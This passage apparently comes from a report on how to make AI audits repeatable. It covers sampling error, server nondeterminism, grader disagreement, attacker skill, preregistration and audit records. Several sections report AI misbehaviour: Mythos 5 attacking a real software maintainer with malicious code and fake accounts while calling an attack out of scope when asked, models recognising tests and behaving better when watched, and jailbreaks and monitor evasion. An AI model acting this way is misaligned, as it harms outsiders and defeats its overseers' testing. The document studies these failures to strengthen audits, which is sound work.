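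The objection to such a "safe harbour" is that a good-faith tester and a criminal may type the same prompts. Brundage and colleagues would therefore protect only auditors who follow established best practices, and would avoid leaving victims of real harm with nobody to hold liable. Researchers could register their tests in advance and report dangerous results privately before making them public. A safe harbour would make outside testing safer for the testers, but it would not give them access to training records.

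### A legal right to look

Even a government's testers can lose access to models when that access depends on goodwill. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relays a Politico report that the White House asked both companies to keep their new September models from the UK AI Security Institute until American authorities had tested them. A US official called this standing policy for every new frontier model. The institute had typically tested models before release, but its skill and independence did little to protect its access once another government objected.

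Draft European rules would give the European Commission much stronger powers. According to the Future of Life Institute, they cover every level of access that a company gives its own employees, and spelling this out would reduce the risk of long court fights. The institute supports strict rules on AI, so its approval is unsurprising, but the legal point is sound. A company can be fined for refusing a regulator's request, but it can refuse an evaluator's with few consequences.

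Those powers would belong to a regulator and the experts it appoints. A private auditor hired by a company under the White House accord would still have to negotiate access to the training records. Legislators could change this by giving AI auditors the rights that British accountants already have, along with a duty to protect trade secrets and a penalty for leaking them.

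## Testing so that the result can be repeated

Even an auditor with sound criteria, no conflicts of interest and good access can get different results from the same test, because an AI system's output can vary each time. A chatbot may refuse a dangerous request on Monday and answer it on Tuesday, although nobody has changed it. If a second auditor contradicts the first, readers need to know whether the cause was chance, the servers, the software around the model or the people who graded the answers, because the remedies differ.

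### How often chance decides the verdict

A language model writes by choosing one word (or part of a word) after another from a list of likely candidates. The choice is partly random, and a setting called temperature controls how often the model takes a less likely candidate. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise in which government AI institutes gave two open models ten attempts at each of 79 hacking puzzles. One model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for 49 percent of the puzzles, and the second model did so for 57 percent. A single attempt at such a puzzle reveals little about whether the model can solve it.

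One run can also miss serious misbehaviour. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. At that rate of 21 percent, a single run would miss the behaviour 79 percent of the time, and an auditor would need 13 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. Even with 43 runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 35 percent.

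Now suppose two auditors each make 100 attempts to get a chatbot to reveal another customer's address. The first succeeds 12 times and the second 6 times. One auditor has found twice the failure rate of the other, but the same significance test as for employer A's hiring figures gives

z = (0.12 − 0.06) / √(0.09 × 0.91 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 1.5

which is below the usual threshold of 1.96. If the chatbot's underlying rate were 9 percent for both auditors, they would see a gap at least this large about one time in six.

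A pass mark turns small differences into opposite verdicts. Say the chatbot passes if at most 10 percent of the attempts succeed, and its true rate is 9 percent, so it ought to pass. With 100 attempts, each auditor has a 71 percent chance of passing it and a 29 percent chance of failing it. They therefore disagree with probability 2 × 0.71 × 0.29, or about 41 percent. More attempts help, but slowly:

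| Attempts by each auditor | Chance that an auditor passes the chatbot | Chance of opposite verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 71% | 41% |
| 1,000 | 88% | 22% |
| 3,000 | 97% | 5% |

The auditors need thousands of attempts here only because the true rate is so close to the pass mark. If the true rate were 3 percent, 100 attempts by each auditor would almost always be enough.

If an auditor sees no failures in 300 conversations, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 percent, at 95 percent confidence. That limit is ten times the one for the 3,000 conversations in the earlier example. On a service with a million conversations a day, a 1 percent rate would mean 10,000 failures a day.

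All of these figures assume that the attempts are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the next. Test items often break this assumption. Suppose the 300 attempts consist of 30 stories, each in ten different wordings. A chatbot that passes with one wording of a story will probably pass with the others. If the results within a story have a correlation of 0.5, ten wordings count as only about 1.8 independent attempts, by the same formula as for correlated auditors. The whole test then counts as about 55 attempts, and the failure rate could be as high as 5 percent. The auditor cannot estimate the correlation from a test without failures, so the cautious choice is to count each story once, which raises the limit to almost 10 percent.

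Running each item ten times reduces the random part of the error to about a third (1/√10), but it doesn't make 30 stories more representative of what customers will type. That requires a wider set of items. Seah and colleagues found that uncertainty about the success rate fell over the first five attempts per puzzle and hardly at all over the next five. After five attempts, an auditor would do better to spend the money on new items. UK AISI has released a tool called optstop that automates this decision, continuing where an estimate is uncertain and stopping where it is precise or stable enough.

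Auditors also have to state whether they are reporting how often a model succeeds on a single attempt or how often it succeeds at least once in several attempts. A model that solves a task on 30 percent of attempts will solve it at least once in ten independent attempts 97 percent of the time (1 − 0.7^10). The single-attempt rate matters to a customer who relies on the model to do the task, while the ten-attempt rate matters more to someone worried about criminals, who can try again after a failure.

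### Servers and silent changes

Identical prompts often produce different answers even at a temperature of zero, where a model always takes the most likely word. This happens because computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it starts from the left, it rounds 1.004 to 1.00 twice and ends with 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, the total is 1.008, which it rounds to 1.01. When two candidate words are almost equally likely, a difference this small can change which one ranks first, and everything the model writes afterwards may differ.

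Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that a graphics chip gives exactly the same result when it repeats the same multiplication 1,000 times. A model's answers to the same prompt can still vary because the server processes requests in batches, and the size of the batch, which depends on how many other people are using the service, changes the order in which numbers are added. According to a summary of the paper on OpenAI's developer forum, one prompt sent 1,000 times produced 80 different answers. After the lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, all 1,000 answers were identical.

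The effect on scores depends heavily on the test. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four small models at temperature zero under 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. On a mathematics exam, one model's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, but the exam has only 30 questions, so 9 points is fewer than three answers. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's accuracy varied by about 1 point. Switching from 16-bit to 32-bit arithmetic, which rounds less, almost eliminated the variation on both tests.

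An auditor who controls the servers can use 32-bit arithmetic or software whose output doesn't depend on batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding such software to SGLang, a free program for running models. An auditor who works through a company's interface can't use either method and has to repeat the test instead.

Forcing a model to give identical answers can also hide failures, and on this point *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) is right to argue against it. A chatbot that gives a harmful answer 5 percent of the time at its normal temperature may give the same harmless answer every time at temperature zero. Fixed outputs are useful for rechecking a particular finding, but an auditor who wants to measure a failure rate should test at the settings customers get.

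A company can also change the model between two tests without announcing it, or even without meaning to. In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's servers made Claude's answers worse. In the worst hour, one of them affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. An auditor testing at that hour would have got results that nobody could repeat a month later. Results can also depend on which company runs the model. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) notes that identical open models have performed differently at different providers, which may compress the model or format its prompts differently.

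Auditors can ask for a fixed version of the model and record which version answered. They can also send the same 50 prompts at the start, middle and end of the audit to check for themselves whether the model has changed. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) cites research that uses such comparisons to detect whether a provider has switched to a cheaper or less precise version. Auditors need to repeat the prompts several times on the first day, though, to learn how much the answers vary when the model hasn't changed.

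### Prompts, tools and broken tests

An AI agent consists of a model and the software around it, which supplies instructions, tools and a limit on how long the agent may work. Two auditors who build this software separately are testing two different agents.

Seah and colleagues changed these parts one at a time for the two models that attempted the hacking puzzles. Asking for step-by-step reasoning alongside a worked example cut one model's success rate from 57 to 51 percent. Removing the tool for running Python, a programming language, had little effect on success rates because the agents found other ways to run it, but one model used 120 times as many tokens on the puzzles. When the researchers analysed all the changes together, neither the prompts nor the tools had a statistically significant effect. The choice of benchmark mattered most, with both models doing far better on those 79 puzzles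 than on a second set of 40 professional-level ones.

The same setting can affect results in one test and not in another. In the hacking strand, raising the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15 cut one model's average score by 39 percent. In the strand on fraud and leaks of private data, Korea's institute tried 11 temperatures between 0 and 1 and found no significant difference in how safely a model behaved. An auditor therefore cannot rely on a different test's finding that temperature has no effect.

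Such findings also go out of date. Doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens made almost no difference to the models in the exercise, which had typically stopped making progress before 1 million. Newer agents use extra time better. In 2026 UK AISI reported that raising the limits changed both the measured capability and how fast frontier capabilities appeared to advance. An auditor who wants to rule out a dangerous ability should keep raising the limit until the score levels off, and publish the score at every limit tested so that a second team with a smaller budget can check some of the results.

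Some differences come from faults in the test itself. One puzzle's instructions named a file "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py", and this caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of missing files, timeouts or similar trouble in 40 percent of one model's failed attempts and 13 percent of the other's. Some of those attempts would have failed anyway. But a broken test makes a model look less capable than it is, which is the dangerous error in an audit of hacking skills. Repeating the test won't expose the fault, because it affects the result in the same way every time. To find it, somebody has to solve each puzzle by hand before the test and read a sample of the failures afterwards.

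### Graders who disagree

When a test produces thousands of answers, another AI model usually decides which ones count as failures. In the fraud and privacy strand, Seah and colleagues compared two AI graders with people. One disagreed with the people on 15 to 36 percent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41 percent. The AI graders were mostly too lenient. For example, some passed an agent that had begun a malicious task and then paused to ask a question, while the people failed it for starting. In Mandarin, however, both AI graders were stricter than the people.

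This kind of error is worse than random error because running more trials doesn't reduce it. Suppose a chatbot's true failure rate is 9 percent. A lenient grader that misses 30 percent of the failures and wrongly flags 1 percent of the good answers will report an average failure rate of 0.09 × 0.70 + 0.91 × 0.01, or 7.2 percent. A strict grader that misses 5 percent and wrongly flags 5 percent will report 13.1 percent. If the chatbot passes with a failure rate below 10 percent, an auditor using the lenient grader will tend to pass it and one using the strict grader will tend to fail it, and testing more conversations won't resolve the disagreement.

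If the auditor knows the grader's error rates, there is a simple correction:

true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) / (1 − miss rate − false alarm rate)

For the strict grader this gives (0.131 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.05 − 0.05), or 9 percent again. To find the error rates, people have to grade a random sample of the answers. The sample has to include answers that the AI grader passed, because an auditor who rechecks only the flagged answers will find the false alarms but none of the misses.

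Human graders also disagree. The institutes' graders had to decide whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name, and whether unblocking a website is always unsafe. Some graders forced every case into a pass or a fail, while others were quicker to mark cases as impossible to assess. Seah and colleagues recommend settling such cases before the test begins. Their AI graders also needed better instructions. The first version described only kinds of failure, so the AI graders flagged successful outcomes.

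AI reviewers can also miss evidence because nobody shows it to them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during tests. The search found three, but it had missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, where Anthropic found a fourth while preparing files for METR. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found the same four and no others as serious. This is good evidence, but a search by an outside team using different software would be better.

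### Attackers who differ in skill

The result of a safeguard test depends on how skilled the attackers are. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to get past the filters on one of its models and obtain answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 participants, four succeeded on all eight. An audit team of five drawn at random from the participants would have had about a 6 percent chance of including at least one of those four, and a team without any of them might sincerely have reported that the filters held.

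Anthropic's volunteers were not professional testers, so the figure exaggerates the problem for a specialist auditor. But defences that pass their own designers' tests often fail against better attackers. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues broke 12 published defences. Their attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them, although the original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero.

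Auditors can depend less on individual talent by using several attackers who work separately and reporting how many hours each one spent. Another team can then compare its own result with one such as "Two of six specialists broke the filter within 40 hours". Automated attacks also help because anyone can run them again. In February 2026 UK AISI announced one that generates "universal jailbreaks" even against the best-defended systems. A universal jailbreak gets past a system's safeguards for many different requests. Automated attacks give every audit a minimum level of skill, and skilled people can then look for what those attacks missed.

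### What the institutes learned by testing together

The best evidence on how different teams test the same AI systems comes from a network of government institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) lists its three published joint exercises. The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot in November 2024. In February 2025, a larger group tested AI systems in several languages and on hacking skills. The third exercise, described by Seah and colleagues, followed in July 2025 without the United States. No later exercise had been published when that review was written, although UK AISI reports that the network met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue work on best practice.

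In the third exercise, Singapore led the strand on fraud and privacy. The institutes translated 156 tasks from English into eight languages, along with the simulated tools that agents needed for them. Singapore ran all the main tests, once for each combination of language and model, and the other institutes graded the results in their own languages. The larger model behaved safely in 33 to 57 percent of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one in 14 to 35 percent.

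The gap between 33 and 57 percent is too large to be chance alone, but it does not show that the model is less safe in some languages, because each language had its own translators and graders. Sometimes a translator changed a name in the task but not in the matching tool, so the tool failed. Differences in how strictly each country graded could also produce part of the gap. The institutes could separate these causes by having two countries grade the same transcripts, as they did for English, where Australia, Japan and Korea checked Singapore's grades.

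One institute ran the main tests in that strand, so they could not measure s_L, the spread between laboratories. The hacking strand came closer to measuring it, because UK AISI, the European Union's AI Office and Australia each ran the two sets of puzzles. They first used shared settings to make sure their set-ups matched, then each made different changes. The strand's analysis is mainly about the effect of those changes.

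A full comparison would give several teams the same model and written method and have them work separately. The results would show auditors where to spend their money. For a chatbot that fails 9 percent of the time, 1,000 trials give a standard deviation within one team (s_r) of about 0.9 percentage points. If differences in software and grading gave a standard deviation between teams (s_L) of 3 points, the overall standard deviation (s_R) would be √(0.9² + 3²), or 3.1 points. Running ten times as many trials would reduce s_R only to 3.0. Halving s_L through clearer grading rules would reduce s_R to about 1.7, for much less money.

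The network improved its method between rounds. After human graders in the second exercise objected that the AI graders' verdicts might influence them, the institutes moved those verdicts to a separate sheet. The models tested in the third exercise are now old and its numbers have little value, but most of its practical advice would apply to an audit today.

### When the model recognises the test

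A test can give the same result every time and still fail to show how the system behaves in use. Volkswagen, for example, sold diesel cars with software that detected an emissions test and reduced pollution until it was over, so any laboratory that followed the official procedure got the same clean result. An AI model can also behave differently during a test, even if nobody programmed it to, because it can pick up clues from the test itself.

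Suppose a model detects 90 percent of an auditor's tests and always behaves well when it does. In the other 10 percent, it misbehaves one time in ten. The auditor will measure a failure rate of 1 percent, and so will every other auditor who runs the same tests. Among customers, where the model detects no test, the rate will be 10 percent. Running more trials will make the auditors more certain of the 1 percent figure, even though it is wrong for customers.

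UK AISI's attempts to explain its July incident show how serious this problem has become. According to its *Incident Report*, the institute had been testing models with open internet access and some safety filters off. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. In its reasoning, the model treated the maintainer as a simulated character.

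Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed that run from just before the attack. They edited the model's summary of its own work to include up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. Then they either let the model continue, with a simulator in place of the internet, or asked it directly about the maintainer. When asked about the maintainer, Mythos 5 usually answered, with about four insertions, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it attacked in every run when left to continue, even with all 16 insertions. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 runs.

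An auditor who only interviewed Mythos 5 would therefore have got a reassuring answer, and a second auditor who did the same would have got the same one. Five of the other models the researchers tested showed the same gap between what they said and what they did, though the size of the gap depended on the wording of the question.

The researchers then built 100 simulated hacking challenges to see how often eight models would attack an outsider. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60 percent of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent. Of two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5.1 tried in 0.3 percent of runs and Opus 5.5 in none. Järviniemi and colleagues could not confidently credit this drop to better alignment, though it may have been the cause. The newer models raised the possibility of an alignment test (a test of whether a model behaves as intended) much more often than Mythos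 5, which did so in only 2 percent of runs.

The results for GPT-6 Astra are hard to interpret for the opposite reason. In 89 percent of its runs, its output described the results of its actions as fabricated. A model may attack more readily in a scenario it classifies as harmless than it would in real life, so the 32 percent attack rate could be too high. GPT-5.5 delivered no attacks, but its output mostly cited practical obstacles as the reason for stopping, so it might attack an easier target.

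Over several generations, models have become more likely to recognize that they are being tested. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic found its Sonnet 4.5 far better than earlier models at noticing tests, and that Mythos Preview appeared to notice them more often than Opus 4.6. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the Mythos Preview system card, reports an increase of around 30 percent in remarks about being tested. Anthropic attributed much of this increase to more refusals and changes in their phrasing, so the number of remarks is an imperfect measure of how often models recognize tests.

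Models could also mention who is asking less often while recognizing it more often. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an experiment, published by Transluce in August, that kept the tasks the same but changed who the model thought was asking. The effects were small on average, but models answered people from AI laboratories more cautiously. Older models sometimes mentioned the person's identity in their written reasoning, but newer ones no longer did, so auditors have less to look for.

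More realistic tests are the obvious remedy, but they carry risks. UK AISI's July test was realistic because it used the real internet, which is also why real people became targets. Simulations are safer, but models find flaws in them. In April, UK AISI reported that an agent in one of its sealed test environments had identified the institute by name and inferred who was operating it.

Auditors can resume tests from transcripts of real work, as in the replays. They can also report how often the model seemed to recognise the test, and give a separate failure rate for the runs in which it did not. That comparison is imperfect because the tests a model recognises may also be the most extreme. With access to the weights, researchers can try to suppress the model's internal signs of recognition and see whether its behaviour changes.

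Auditors can also examine how the model behaves with real customers. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behavior when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replied that random samples of past conversations don't reveal new problems before they happen. Both are right, and auditors should use samples of real conversations mainly to check the tests. If a model deceives 1 in 1,000 users in tests but 1 in 50 in real conversations of the same kind, the tests are flawed.

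Järviniemi and colleagues also recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model describes its situation as a simulation. Mythos 5 described a real person as part of a simulation, so auditors can't assume that models make this mistake only in the laboratory.

### How much should be repeatable

An accountant might object that this demands more of AI audits than of financial ones. Two accountants who each pick 60 invoices from the same company will pick different ones and find different errors. They also use judgement, for example about whether a customer will ever pay an old bill. Auditing standards require them to follow a sound method, but nobody expects them to find the same errors.

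This reply is fair for individual results, since two teams shouldn't be expected to both count nine failures in 100. But readers act on the verdict, and opposite verdicts 41 percent of the time would make it nearly worthless in close cases. The method can make such contradictions rare by allowing a third outcome, "too close to call." With 100 attempts and a pass mark of 10 percent, the auditor could pass the chatbot only at four failures or fewer and fail it only at 16 or more. If the true rate is 9 percent, two auditors will then contradict each other less than once in 500 pairs of audits, but each will report "too close to call" about 94 percent of the time. A company that wants a clearer answer can pay for more attempts or improve the chatbot.

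The objection to requiring repeatability is stronger for open-ended attack testing. The METR employee who spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system found weaknesses because nobody had told them where to look. A fixed script would have made the work easier to repeat but much less useful.

Other auditors need to be able to repeat the finding, but the search that led to it can be unplanned. Once an attacker has discovered that a certain message switches off the monitoring, any competent team can send that message 100 times and count how often it works. A report that nobody found a weakness is much weaker evidence, because it gives other auditors no attack to repeat. Such a report should state how many people searched, with what skills and access, and for how long.

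An audit can combine fixed tests with free exploration. The fixed tests are the same for every company and every year, so their results can be compared. Auditors also explore freely to look for problems that the fixed tests miss, and they add each new weakness they find to the next year's fixed tests.

### Registering the plan and hiding the questions

Even with a repeatable method, an auditor can choose a convenient result. Suppose a chatbot's true failure rate is 12 percent and the audit allows at most 10 percent. The chatbot will still pass a test of 100 attempts about one time in three. If the auditor may run the test three times and report the best result, the chance of a pass rises to about 70 percent. The auditor needn't be dishonest, and may simply look for problems such as a clumsy prompt or an overly strict grader only after a bad result.

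Auditors could prevent this by registering a plan before they start, as medical researchers do. The plan would include the claim under test, the system version, the number of attempts, the settings, the grading rules, the pass mark and the conditions for leaving out a result. It should also specify when testing will stop. Auditors can stop once the estimate is precise enough, but stopping as soon as the chatbot passes is another way of picking the best result.

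Evaluators who register a plan can still follow up unexpected results, as long as the report separates the planned tests from the later ones. The auditor should test an unexpected result again on fresh data before reporting how often it occurs. UK AISI's replays began with an unforeseen accident, and the researchers then designed 100 new scenarios to find out how common the behaviour was.

Publishing the plan in full would tell the company what to prepare for, so the auditor can publish a cryptographic hash of it instead. The hash is a short code computed from the file, and it changes if anyone alters a single character. After the audit, the auditor shows the plan to a regulator or a second auditor, who recomputes the hash and checks whether it matches the published one.

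Secret questions make a test harder to repeat, since a second team can't rerun questions it can't see. A neutral body could keep a pool of several thousand questions and give each auditor a random selection. Two auditors would then use different questions, but their results should agree within the margin of error. The body could publish a few examples so that outsiders can judge whether the questions are sensible.

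The questions also become less secret each time they are used. When an auditor tests a model through a company's interface, every question reaches the company's servers. The company can promise not to read the questions or train on them, or it can let the auditor run the model on separate machines. The auditor can also mix old questions with new ones to check whether the model does better on the old ones. If a chatbot fails 2 percent of 500 questions from last year's audit and 8 percent of 500 new ones of the same difficulty, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (z is about 4.4), and the company should have to explain it.

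## Keeping a record that another auditor can follow

An auditor who wants to compare this year's chatbot with last year's needs the old questions, settings and transcripts, kept in a form that an outsider can use. Accountants have long had rules for keeping such records, but AI evaluators mostly decide for themselves what to keep and for how long.

### What accountants and aircraft makers keep

The PCAOB's *AS 1215* governs audit papers in the United States. The version that the SEC, the American securities regulator, published in 2004 requires the papers to enable "an experienced auditor, having no previous connection with the engagement" to understand what the team did and when, what evidence it found and what it concluded. The international standard, ISA 230, requires nearly the same thing.

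Suppose an auditor checks whether customers really owe a company $4 million. The file records which invoices the auditor picked and why, and what the auditor did about customers who never answered. It also includes the letters to those customers and their replies. A new colleague could repeat the check from the file alone. The auditor may explain the papers orally, but can't use an oral explanation to replace a missing paper.

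American auditors must keep their papers for at least seven years, a rule that the PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 3* traces to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The international minimum is normally five years. The PCAOB has also cut the time for assembling the final file from 45 days to 14, according to an SEC notice. The largest firms switched first, and the rest must follow for financial years that began on or after 15 December 2025. After the deadline, auditors may add a paper if they note who added it, when and why, but they may not remove one. Much of this strictness is a response to Arthur Andersen's shredding of documents, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act also made it a crime to knowingly destroy audit papers.

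Aviation software has to meet more detailed requirements. If a failure could bring down the aircraft, DO-178C sets 71 objectives, and for 30 of them somebody other than the author has to do the checking. Besides linking requirements, code and tests in both directions, developers have to show that their tests exercise the code thoroughly. Take a program that warns the crew when cabin pressure is low and the aircraft is in flight. Three tests are enough to show that each condition matters:

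- Pressure is low in flight, and the warning sounds.
- Pressure is normal in flight, and it stays silent.
- Pressure is low on the ground, and it stays silent.

The developers also keep an index that lists the exact version of every file and of the tools that turned the files into a working program, so an investigator can, years later, rebuild the software that passed.

### Why AI breaks the chain

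A language model consists of billions of numbers set by training and a fairly short program that multiplies them. No line of that program corresponds to a requirement such as "suggest a helpline when a teenager hints at self-harm", so nobody can trace the requirement to the code. Checking which lines the tests run doesn't help either, because a single question about the weather runs nearly all of them. An auditor can still trace a claim to a test and its results, and a model to its training data.

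Outsiders know little about that data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40, and training data was among the most opaque subjects. Part of the fall may be because the 2025 edition changed the questions and added new companies, but some companies did disclose less than before. AI21 Labs, for example, stopped publishing its figures for computing power, energy and emissions. IBM scored 95, so fuller disclosure is possible.

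None of the 13 adequately disclosed how much its training data overlaps with the tests it reports. If a model has trained on the test questions, it may score highly only because it memorised the answers. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors add "canary" data to their test files, such as a unique string of random characters. A model that can later complete the string has probably trained on those files.

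Developers also use existing models to build new ones. A company may start from someone else's open model, train it on text that a second model generated, and use a third to grade its answers. A fault in any of the three can carry over to the new model. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) offers a template for recording these dependencies, including which models provided feedback during training and how much of that feedback people verified.

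Developers often don't keep such records. Verma and colleagues report that many see documentation as slow and optional, and that the rules are vaguer and less strictly enforced than in healthcare. The European Union's AI Act requires technical documentation and automatic logs for high-risk systems, such as hiring tools. The documentation must be kept for ten years, but the logs need only be kept for six months, so an auditor who comes once a year could find half the year's logs gone.

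The model an auditor documents may differ from the one customers get, even if the documentation is good. In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick took second place on LMArena, a public ranking of chatbots. Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, and the version it released ranked far lower. An auditor should record the whole product, including its hidden instructions and filters, and check that customers use the same one.

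### What published reports leave out

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examines three of the most detailed company reports from spring 2025, those for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It covers only tests of chemical and biological knowledge. All three reports fell short on seven of 23 criteria. None included an example question, a full account of how the testers had prompted the model, or a statement of which results would have changed the company's conclusion. The three researchers had helped write the criteria, which appeared after the company reports, so these gaps did not breach an agreed standard.

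These omissions can hide a danger. For example, Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added the experts' scores, the model outscored the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, although the experts had answered a harder version of one test.

*Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in a much larger collection of about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. At least one basic setting, usually the temperature or the limit on answer length, was missing in 96.5 percent of the cases compared. Every test of an AI agent lacked details of the agent's plan and limits. For 180 combinations of model and test, both the developer and an outsider had reported a result. The outsiders supplied 17 percent of the basic settings on average, and the developers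 supplied none.

Software collected these results from leaderboards and other public sources, so it may have missed settings in long documents, which a reader would also have to find. Where several organisations reported the same measurement, 52 percent of comparisons differed by more than the 5 percent threshold that Ghosh and colleagues set. Without the settings, nobody can tell whether chance or a different set-up caused these differences.

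Reports reveal even less about the people who did the work. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 20 evaluation reports by developers and outside groups from 2023 to early 2025. Seven stated what access or resources the evaluators had, and only three gave any details about how the organisation had chosen them, their conflicts of interest or their contracts. Newer reports that follow AEF-1 should include more about conflicts of interest, since that standard requires evaluators to disclose them.

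### One finding from start to finish

A good record for a single finding does not have to be long. This invented one uses the earlier example of a chatbot for teenagers:

| Entry | What the auditor keeps |
|---|---|
| Claim | "Our chatbot responds safely when a teenager hints at self-harm" (company website, 2 October) |
| Criterion | In 1,000 test conversations, the chatbot never describes a method and suggests a helpline at least 950 times. Registered on 12 October. |
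| Model and settings | App version 8.1, the model's version number, the hidden instructions, filters on, temperature 0.7, answers of up to 800 tokens. Tested on 2 to 4 November. |
| Test version | Third edition of the question set, with a hash of the file |
| Raw outputs | All 1,000 transcripts, each with a number and a time |
| Grading rule | A helpline counts if the teenager sees a working number or link at any point. An AI model grades everything, and two people regrade 200 conversations. |
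| Judgement | No methods described. Helpline suggested 952 times, after a correction. Criterion met, with reasons for 11 borderline cases. |
| Reviewer | A colleague who took no part in the test read 60 transcripts and signed on 20 November |
| Company response | The company disputed eight failures because the app shows a helpline banner that the transcripts omit. The auditor replayed them in the app, saw the banner in five, and raised the count from 947 to 952. |

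The chatbot missed the pass mark by three on the first count and cleared it by two after the company objected. Each entry therefore matters:

- If the claim is missing, a reader may take 952 as proof that the chatbot is safe for teenagers in general.
- If the criterion is missing, nobody can check that the pass mark was 950 before the auditor saw the score.
- Without the model and settings, a parent cannot find out whether the result covers the app that a child uses today.
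- Without the test version, next year's auditor cannot tell whether a score of 930 means a worse chatbot or harder questions.
- Losing the transcripts makes regrading impossible. If one of the helplines turns out to have closed in October, nobody can count how many replies recommended it.
- Losing the grading rule leaves two defensible counts, 947 and 952, with opposite verdicts.
- If the auditor keeps the transcripts but not the reasons for the judgement, a second auditor who counts 949 cannot work out where they disagree.
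- With no reviewer named, the person who ran the test may be the only one who ever looked at it.
- If the company's response is missing, readers never learn that its objection turned a fail into a pass.

The test version also matters in practice. OpenAI reported that o3 scored 59 percent on a test of practical virology, the same as its predecessor o1. Each question in that version had one correct choice. SecureBio later tested both models in its recommended format, which requires finding every correct choice, and o3 scored 44 percent against 35 percent for o1. Reed and colleagues point out that the easier format may have hidden real progress in a dangerous skill. Someone who had only the test's name and o3's two scores might even conclude that the model had got worse.

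A full file also helps a second auditor find mistakes in the first auditor's reasoning. In the example, the company looked for failures that should have been passes, but nobody looked for passes that should have been failures. If three of the replies that passed gave a dead phone number, the number of passes drops to 949 and the chatbot fails.

### Checklists and the software behind them

In 2020, Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of them at Google, published the best-known early method for auditing AI in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. Their internal audit has five stages: scoping, mapping, collecting documents, testing and reflection. They borrowed the "design history file" from makers of medical devices, who must keep records of how a product was developed. Auditors collect the documents before they test, so they find gaps early. But people have to gather the documents by hand, and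 an internal team relies on its employer to act on what it finds.

Staufer and colleagues propose audit cards to record the circumstances of an audit: who the auditors are, what they evaluated and how, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed the work. For the helpline finding, the card would show that the auditor had three days for testing. Staufer and colleagues admit that cards mean extra work for small teams and that readers cannot easily verify what auditors write on them.

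STREAM, the checklist that Reed and colleagues used, covers the test itself in more detail. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) present the checklist, which they developed with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Its 28 items cover the threat, the questions and grading, the prompting, the results, the human comparison and the interpretation. For example, a company that uses an AI grader must name the model and state whether anyone compared its grades with human grades. The first version covers only chemistry and biology benchmarks, but most of its items would suit the helpline test just as well.

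However, forms have often failed because busy people don't fill them in. Ghosh and colleagues instead use software to collect existing details. Their system also breaks a vague score into its parts. For example, it records "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" as the accuracy on one section of a particular 500-question version, as reported by one named testing firm. This makes the score easier to trace, but the software cannot recover a setting that nobody published.

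Auditors have had few tools for managing data and communicating results. Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) catalogued 390 audit tools and interviewed 35 practitioners for *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*. Most of the tools helped people set standards or measure performance. Only two were for communicating results, none was for managing or cleaning audit data, and they found no registry of audit reports. One government auditor estimated that 90 percent of the work was figuring out what the tables and columns of data meant. Practitioners also said that companies often left out model versions and data sources.

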